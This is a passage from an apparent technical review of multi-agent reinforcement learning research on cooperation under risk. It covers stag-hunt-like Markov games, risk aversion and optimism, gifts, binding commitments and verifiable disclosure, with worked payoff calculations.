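In Harvest, plants appear at random, up to four at a time, and mature after a while. Picking a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while picking a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Both agents score more if they both wait, but an agent that waits may lose the plant to a partner that picks it young. Peysakhovich and Lerer kept the average lifetime of a plant at 20 steps and varied how much of that time it spent young.

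In Escalation, one square is lit. If both agents step onto it together, each gets 1 point and an adjacent square lights up. They can continue for up to 50 steps. If one agent breaks the streak, the game ends and the other agent receives a penalty proportional to the length of the streak.

In **Escalation Pong**, the agents play a version of the Atari game Pong in which each hit gives both of them 1 point. If an agent misses the ball, the other agent pays a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far. A patch of the screen gets brighter as the rally continues, so the agents can tell how large the penalty has become. The agents trained on 380,000 games.

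In all four games, pairs coordinated less as the risk increased, and prosocial rewards helped. The benefit was smallest in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest. In both games, pairs ended up cooperating either always or never. In the two escalation games, scores changed gradually with the risk and with prosociality, because agents can learn to cooperate for a few steps, then a few more.

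### Risk that grows during an episode

In Escalation, unlike the running game, the penalty for a single failure grows the longer the agents have cooperated. Suppose the penalty equals the length of the streak, T, and an agent that quits loses nothing. Ignoring the points it could earn later, a selfish agent should continue only if its partner is at least T/(1 + T) likely to continue. This threshold is 0.50 after one step, 0.80 after four and 0.95 after nineteen. If its partner fails to continue on one step in twenty, the agent should therefore consider quitting after 19 steps. The prospect of later points makes continuing more attractive, but the penalty keeps growing while the reward for each step stays at 1.

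If two agents that quit together also lose nothing, weighting both agents' rewards equally halves this threshold, so it never rises above one half, however long the streak gets. A prosocial agent stands to lose as much as a selfish one if its partner quits, but it also counts the loss its own quitting would cause its partner, and the two losses grow together. This may be why prosociality led to longer cooperation in these games.

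### Why one prosocial agent helps in Harvest but not in Markov Stag Hunt

Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to what the agents encounter while they are still moving at random.

In Harvest, an agent that wanders will often pick a mature plant by accident and discover that it is worth 2. If one agent has already learned to wait, more plants survive to maturity, so the other agent can discover their value more easily.

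In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag heads for the nearer agent, which is likely to step onto it while its partner is elsewhere. The two catch the stag only if the partner happens to wander onto the same square at the same moment. The chased agent usually loses points and learns to keep away from the stag.

As a rough estimate, if the partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, an agent that steps onto the stag finds its partner there one time in 25. A joint hunt gives a reward of 5, so the agent's average reward is 0.2 − 0.96g, which is negative whenever the penalty g is above about 0.21. A prosocial agent counts half its own loss, which raises the limit only to about 0.42. With a penalty of 1, both kinds of agent would learn to avoid the stag before discovering the reward for hunting it together.

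If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to join a partner who would otherwise be hurt. In another version, the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because they were so unlikely to step onto it together by chance.

The payoffs also favour a single prosocial agent in Harvest. When both agents can reach a young plant, each gets 2 if both wait. If only one waits, it gets nothing and the other gets 1. If both try to pick the plant, each has an even chance of getting 1, worth 0.5 on average. This is a generalized stag hunt, and the theorem's formula gives a guaranteed level of prosociality of 0.5, the level used in the experiments. An agent that weighs both rewards equally values the young plant the same whichever of them gets it, so it risks nothing by waiting for its partner. This simplified version of Harvest ignores the time spent waiting and the chance that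 a plant dies before anyone picks it. In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 whatever the partner does, so the guarantee requires a level close to 1.

Policies that neither agent ends up using can also decide the outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in Harvest, the time a plant spends young changes what agents earn while they are moving at random, and so which policy looks better early in training, even though it doesn't change what two patient agents or two impatient ones earn. In the running game, the payoff from hunting alone has a similar effect, but it is a single number that a designer can read off a table. A grid game has a huge number of half-learned policies, and their payoffs depend on details such as which way the stag moves. The design of the neural network can also make some policies easier to learn than others.

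### A harsher penalty is not a more cautious agent

Peysakhovich and Lerer varied risk by changing the game's penalty for failed cooperation (in Harvest, the chance of losing a plant). Every agent maximised its average reward, which included its partner's reward if the agent was prosocial, so they did not test risk-averse learning. Their experiments show that even learners with no dislike of variable rewards avoid cooperation when its failure carries a larger average penalty.

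Penalties and risk aversion can raise the threshold by the same amount. In the two-agent matrix game, a risk-neutral agent's threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875 when the payoff from hunting alone drops from −2 to −6. An entropic risk-aversion level of about 0.4 has the same effect when that payoff stays at −2.

Learning could still go differently in the two cases. With a partner that acts at random, foraging is better than hunting by 3 under the harsher penalty, but by only about 1.7 for the risk-averse agent, so the harsher penalty would probably make agents give up hunting sooner. The 2017 results therefore make it plausible that risk aversion would have a similar effect in grid games, but this still needs testing.

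*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) proves that policy-gradient learners are very unlikely to learn to hunt together when the payoff from hunting alone is low enough. It then makes the agents risk-seeking by giving more weight to the best outcomes, rather than changing the penalty for hunting alone. In a stag hunt repeated ten times, the risk-seeking agents put more weight on the potential payoff from cooperating.

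### Risk aversion in recent Markov games

Several experiments from 2026 vary risk aversion in games with many moves. The grid stag hunt by Gonzales and colleagues, adapted from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent test games, is the closest to a direct test. The more risk-averse pairs settled on hunting hares, but the results come from a single random seed, so they can't show how often another training run would end the same way.

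Gonzales and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, where two agents share a small kitchen. The agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch it with a plate and deliver it. Each delivery gives both agents 20 points. Here, pairs at every level of risk aversion learned to earn similar returns.

Moderate risk aversion also made the pairs more robust. When one partner repeated a fixed action on 30% of steps, moderately averse pairs kept 60–80% of their normal return, while less averse and risk-neutral pairs kept less than 40%. In the stag hunt, the most averse pairs were robust because they had stopped attempting the task that needed a partner, but in Overcooked the agents kept making soup, so their caution had no obvious downside.

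They also paired risk-averse agents with agents trained by a risk-neutral method that calculates a Nash equilibrium at each step. With moderate risk aversion, the risk-averse agent earned about two to three times as much as its partner, though the team didn't necessarily do well. Both agents get the same reward for a delivery, so the gap presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as placing an onion or picking up a plate. The risk-averse agents may have done more of the work, much as Qu and colleagues found in their cooking game.

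In Zhang and Mazumdar's grid world, where defecting was the riskier choice, training was more stable with risk aversion than without it. They also ran two standard multi-agent algorithms, MAPPO and MADDPG, five times each, and neither produced stable rewards. The instability is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of their own algorithm. Ganguly and colleagues start from a general Markov game but study only the single-state version, so their theory doesn't cover the effects of movement or delayed rewards.

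### Harvest and Cleanup today

Many recent studies use a version of Harvest that differs from the 2017 game. In the current version, as *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes it, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and stop growing back in areas that the agents have picked clean. Agents can also use a beam to temporarily remove one another from play.

With two agents, this Harvest can be a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured these average rewards per step:

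| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Agent defects | 0.90 | 0.06 |

Defecting here means stunning the other agent and picking everything. Defecting always earns a higher reward than cooperating, so there is no cooperation threshold for risk aversion to raise.

In the table, two cooperators get 0.60 between them, but a defector and its victim get 0.89. Total payoff is therefore highest when one agent stuns the other and harvests alone. *Gossip Agents* reports a similar pattern from earlier work, in which agents eventually sustained the apples by removing competitors from play. A healthy supply of apples in this game is therefore weak evidence of cooperation.

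Cleanup, another common test, is closer to a public goods game. Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses it to study different levels of altruism, continuing the work on prosocial rewards. Language models have the same incentive to leave the cleaning to others in a variant from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where one agent planned to harvest while relying on the others to clean.

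*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a harder version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. The failures make the result of cleaning more uncertain, but they change the environment rather than the agents' attitude to risk.

### Private information over many steps

Private information should be harder to deal with in a long game. A single agent in an environment it can't fully see can summarise everything it has observed as probabilities over the possible states. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that this no longer works with two agents, because each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on observations only the other has made. In the one-step stag hunt with private signals, a hunter had to reason about only one signal it couldn't see. If a partner instead receives one of two possible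 signals at each step of a longer game, it could have any of 1,024 signal histories after ten steps.

Experiments in Markov games have mostly limited what agents can see without making some agents better informed than others. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), independent learners play Cleanup and a similar harvesting game without seeing one another's rewards. They see the whole map in the main experiments, while in another condition each sees only a 15×15 window around itself. The windows give each agent some private information, but the design gives no agent an advantage.

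Other studies cover only part of the problem. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) uses grid worlds with several kinds of limited information, but all agents share one reward. In one of them, only one of three treasures has value, and the agents can find out which by visiting an "oracle". Both agents receive the same observations, so neither can mislead or exploit the other. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) makes agents in Harvest unequal in the value of their apples or the reach of their beams, but not in what they know.

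None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, varies both risk aversion and private information in the same Markov game. The grid stag hunt would be a natural place to try it. Researchers could draw a new payoff for hares in each episode, give each hunter its own noisy reading of that payoff, and train pairs at several levels of risk aversion. In the one-step version, the predicted cutoffs were foraging payoffs of 2 for risk-neutral hunters and about 0.67 for hunters at an entropic level of 1. Nobody yet knows whether learners that have to walk to the stag, and can watch each other on the way, would have similar cutoffs.

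## Changes that restore the cooperative outcome

Risk aversion raises the cooperation threshold in the running game, so risk seeking should lower it. The threshold formula for entropic risk also works with negative risk-aversion levels, which describe an agent that gives extra weight to good outcomes. The threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.54 at a level of −0.5 and to 0.36 at −1. At levels below about −0.61, the threshold is under one half, so the agent prefers to hunt even with a partner that acts at random, as partners do early in learning. Risk-neutral learners usually give up on hunting at that stage.

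### Optimism as a taste for risk

Researchers first made learners optimistic with rules of thumb, such as reacting less to bad results than to good ones. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives optimism from entropic risk instead. Its agents value a joint policy as if an imagined helper could improve everyone's behaviour, with a penalty that grows the further the helper moves from what the agents actually do. The helper plays the same role as the imagined adversary in strategic risk aversion, except that it tries to improve the outcome rather than worsen it.

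The helper can't alter a deterministic policy, because the penalty would be infinite. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among deterministic policies, the fixed points of optimistic learning are the Nash equilibria of the original game. Optimism therefore can't move a pair of agents away from a poor equilibrium once both play it deterministically. It can only help earlier, while both agents still vary their behaviour.

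In one test, two agents each move around a ring of four positions. They do best if both stand at position 2, but lose 10 if one of them is a step away. Position 4 has a lower reward, but they lose less there if one of them is a step away. Risk-neutral agents spent most of their time at 4 and optimistic agents at 2. This test used exact values, which real learners would have to estimate.

The second test, in which two agents tilt a table to keep a ball centred, is less convincing. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version scored 169.2 on average, an older optimistic method 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The optimistic runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 against 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

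In both the tests and the theory, all agents receive the same reward. When rewards differ, optimism can make an agent more likely to free-ride. In the game where one contributor is enough, an optimistic agent with a risk-aversion level of −1 free-rides if its partner contributes more than 48% of the time, compared with 60% for a risk-neutral agent.

### A bonus that fades during training

*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* covers agents with separate rewards. It starts from a theorem about ordinary policy-gradient learners whose initial probabilities of hunting are spread evenly from 0 to 1. According to the theorem, a pair learns to hunt with probability (1 − threshold)², the chance that both start above the threshold. For thresholds above one half, the correct probability is twice that, because a pair with one member below the threshold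 still learns to hunt if their initial probabilities average more than the threshold. In the paper's stag hunt, where joint hunting yields 2, foraging 1 and hunting alone −10, the corrected probability is still only 1 in 72.

The proposed Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policy (ARSP) algorithm learns the whole distribution of returns from each action instead of just the average. When choosing an action, it adds two bonuses to each action's average return. The first comes from reweighting the distribution towards better outcomes. At a strength of 1, for example, the agent treats a partner who hunts half the time like one who hunts 84% of the time. The second rewards actions whose above-median returns are widely spread. Both bonuses shrink during training, so the finished agent maximises its average return.

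Agents played the stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds at a time, seeing the result of the previous round. Over five runs per method, ARSP pairs learned to cooperate in every round of both games. None of the other methods did so reliably, including one that was also risk-seeking, so risk-seeking alone doesn't guarantee cooperation.

ARSP also did best in two grid games, Monster-Hunt and a version of Escalation. Monster-Hunt is much like the Markov Stag Hunt, with a monster in place of the stag and apples in place of the plants. An agent loses 10 points for meeting the monster alone and gains 2 for eating an apple. Agents trained with most other methods learned to avoid the monster and eat apples, but ARSP pairs learned to stand together and wait for the monster. Without the risk-seeking bonus, agents in the grid games learned more slowly and did worse. With neither the bonus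 nor the partner prediction described below, they learned nothing useful.

An optimistic agent is vulnerable to a partner that won't cooperate. ARSP therefore also learns to predict its partner's actions, and keeps updating that part of its network after training, when it no longer receives rewards. The average returns per episode were:

| Game | Cooperative partner | Uncooperative partner, no prediction | Uncooperative partner, with prediction |
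|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| Monster-Hunt | 21.36 | −15.03 | −12.07 |
| Escalation | 11.3 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

The −100 comes from hunting alone in all ten rounds. With prediction, the agent usually hunts once, loses 10, and forages from then on. Foraging in every round would have earned it 10, so even one failed hunt loses as much as a whole game of foraging earns. Prediction barely helps in Monster-Hunt.

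Cooperation can also fail later, once the bonuses have faded and the ordinary threshold applies again. In this stag hunt, an agent then needs a partner that hunts about 92% of the time. Ganguly and colleagues call this problem the "Optimist's Hangover", in which optimistic agents discover cooperation, then abandon it when a partner becomes noisy. They damp updates to try to prevent this. Keeping the optimism permanently would also prevent it, but in the running game an agent with a level of −1 would then keep hunting with a partner who hunts 40% of the time, earning 1.6 a round instead of 3.

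### Why "loss aversion" seemed to help

*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2019) appears to contradict all this, because it reports that loss aversion made agents coordinate sooner. In its game, two agents repeatedly choose between a high reward and a low one, and get nothing if both choose the same one. They can settle into a pattern where one agent always takes the high reward, or they can take turns.

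Loss aversion here means a penalty for earning less than the partner over the last two rounds, not a dislike of variable returns. With the penalty set at half the shortfall, pairs learned to take turns within 10,000 rounds, compared with about 25 rounds for people playing the game. Without the penalty, turn-taking emerged reliably only if agents chose once per round, weighted future rewards heavily and trained for more than 100,000 rounds.

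The penalty works because an agent that always gets the low reward becomes dissatisfied and contests the high one. But taking turns gives the pair the same total as one agent always winning, so the penalty mainly improves fairness. In the running game, the same penalty would make cooperation harder. A lone hunter earns 3 less than its foraging partner, so a penalty of half the current round's shortfall cuts its payoff from 0 to −1.5 and raises the threshold for hunting to 0.82.

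### Gifts and compensation

A transfer between the agents changes the threshold only if it depends on what the recipient does. If an agent receives a gift of 10 whether it hunts or forages, both choices become worth 10 more and the threshold stays at 0.75.

Suppose instead that an agent that forages while its partner hunts must pay the partner an amount s. The lone hunter now gets s and the forager 3 − s, so

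cooperation threshold = (3 − s) / 4.

A payment of 1 from the forager to the lone hunter lowers the threshold to 0.50, and a payment of 1.5 lowers it to 0.375, the same as when both agents weigh each other's rewards equally. With a payment of 3, hunting carries no risk. Part of the effect comes from making foraging less attractive, so if an outsider paid the lone hunter 1 instead, the threshold would fall only to 0.67. Two agents that hunt together pay nothing.

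*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* tests the unconditional kind of gift. Along with hunting or foraging, each agent can give its partner 10. The table shows how often pairs of deep Q-learners ended up hunting, out of 1,024 runs:

| Payoff from hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts also raised the rate from 0% to 19.7% in a ten-round version, and from 5.1% to 7.4% in groups of four. The paper attributes the effect to gifts reducing the recipient's risk, but a gift that arrives whichever action the recipient chooses can't make hunting safer relative to foraging. The rates with gifts are almost the same at all three penalties for hunting alone, and not far below the 25% expected if each agent settled on an action by coin toss. Perhaps gifts of 10 add so much noise to early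 rewards that the penalty hardly matters.

The paper also calculates that gifts help policy-gradient learners, and the cause is easier to trace in their case. These learners strengthen an action according to how often they take it and how far it beats their average reward. Giving away 10 lowers that average, so hunting and foraging without a gift both look good by comparison, and whichever the agent already does more often grows faster. For example, when the threshold is 0.875, two agents that each hunt 80% of the time drift to foraging without gifts. If each also starts out giving gifts half the time, they end up hunting. A pair that began by mostly foraging would instead be pushed toward foraging.

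Gifts disappear by the end of training because giving always reduces the giver's own reward. The paper proves that, for this reason, adding gifts to a one-shot game leaves its original equilibria unchanged. The same self-interest undermines a promise to compensate a lone hunter, since an agent that has just foraged would rather keep its payoff of 3. Such a promise requires either enforcement or future rounds in which breaking it has consequences.

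When promises are enforced, agents still have to find a good one. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) shows that the best promise is easy to compute for two agents with no private information. If there are more than two agents and only one commits, the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

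If agents can make binding promises, they can also agree on the actions themselves. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) adds two stages to each round of a game. Each agent first proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, they must take the actions they proposed. Otherwise, they all choose freely.

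In the running game, this removes the risk of cooperating. An agent that accepts a plan for both to hunt gets 4 if its partner also accepts. If the partner refuses, the agent is no worse off than if it had refused too. The agent doesn't need to trust its partner, so its attitude to risk no longer matters.

Zhu and colleagues tested agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, but they rejected plans in which only the partner would defect and defected whenever they had no agreement. Independent learners and agents that could offer each other payments ended up defecting. In another game, no single-round agreement could benefit both agents, but they learned to commit to taking turns over several rounds. In a public goods game with a multiplication factor of 1.5, groups of two to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals.

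Refusing every plan is still an equilibrium, so the agents still need to discover good proposals. The most successful version of the method penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than free choice. The method also needs something that can enforce the plan. Enforcement deals with mistrust, but the method does not address private information, because every agent sees the same state of the game.

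### Messages and evidence

The simplest way to deal with private information is to let agents talk, but their messages can be uninformative. Suppose foraging yields a reward of 3 when both agents forage and 3.5 when the partner hunts, perhaps because there is less competition for hares. A partner that plans to forage then gains if the agent hunts, so it promises to hunt, just as a partner that plans to hunt would, and the agent can't use the promise to tell them apart.

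In the running example, a forager gets 3 either way and has no reason to lie, so its promise could be believable. Learners may still fail to use promises. Early in training, messages are random, so the best response is to ignore them, and once everyone ignores them, no sender has a reason to make them meaningful.

Verified evidence can restore trade in Akerlof's used-car market. Suppose owners can prove their cars' quality at no cost, and only owners of cars with quality below q stay silent. Buyers value the average unproven car at 0.75q, but an owner whose car is just below q could prove its quality and get nearly 1.5q. That owner therefore discloses, which lowers q, and the same reasoning applies again until every owner has disclosed and every car sells.

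Disclosure doesn't always go that far, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows: there can also be equilibria in which the informed side withholds some of what it could prove. Evidence can mislead, too, if its owner chooses which tests to report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only some of the results. The sender loses part of the benefit of its public commitment if it could gain by being selective and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run.

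*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that being able to disclose can hurt the discloser in some equilibria. If buyers in the take-it-or-leave-it sale can prove what the item is worth to them, the seller can treat silence as a sign of the highest possible value, 1, and charge that price. Buyers then have nothing to lose by disclosing, and the seller charges each one its full value. Every sale goes through, which raises the average total gain from 3/8 to 1/2, but the buyer's share falls from 1/8 to zero.

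In the stag hunt with private signals, the hunters could show each other their readings of the foraging payoff. Sharing them would restore both equilibria, so the hunters would still need a binding plan or enough trust to cooperate.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, combine evidence with commitment. In their motivating example, one country proposes a split of disputed territory, and a second country can accept or go to war. The second country may be strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Letting inspectors in would prove its strength but also reveal the weak point, which the first country would then attack.

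Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the second country wins 80% of the time if strong and 20% if weak. If there is a one-in-four chance that it is strong, the first country does best by offering 0.1. A weak country accepts, and a strong one fights because it expects 0.7 from war. Proving its strength would earn the strong country an offer of 0.7, no better than war, and expose its weak point, so it stays silent and they fight.

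A conditional commitment solves this. The second country agrees to inspection only if the first has bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.8 and not to exploit the weak point. Both are then 0.1 better off than in a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices for making such commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much, on average, as it could secure while the others punish it. This includes efficient bargains that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out, because agents don't need an incentive to be honest when their information is verified. If an agent's device doesn't match the others', they reveal nothing to it and punish it.

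Cooperation that requires identical devices is fragile, so an alternative is to use programs that simulate one another and cooperate with any program that cooperates back. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff.

Letting agents read each other's code requires extreme transparency. Each agent has to be sure that the code it reads controls its partner, yet reading the code could reveal information the partner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment that outputs only their decisions. Zhu and colleagues consider it impractical to reveal strategies or source code, and their agents reveal only proposed actions.

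Independently built agents might also be unable to read each other's commitments, or might aim for different efficient outcomes. The theorem permits bad outcomes as well as good ones, so two stag hunters could use these devices and still end up foraging. The results are purely theoretical. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that neural networks could learn to make the decisions that the paper's program leaves to the designer, but they don't test whether agents trained this way would learn to disclose.
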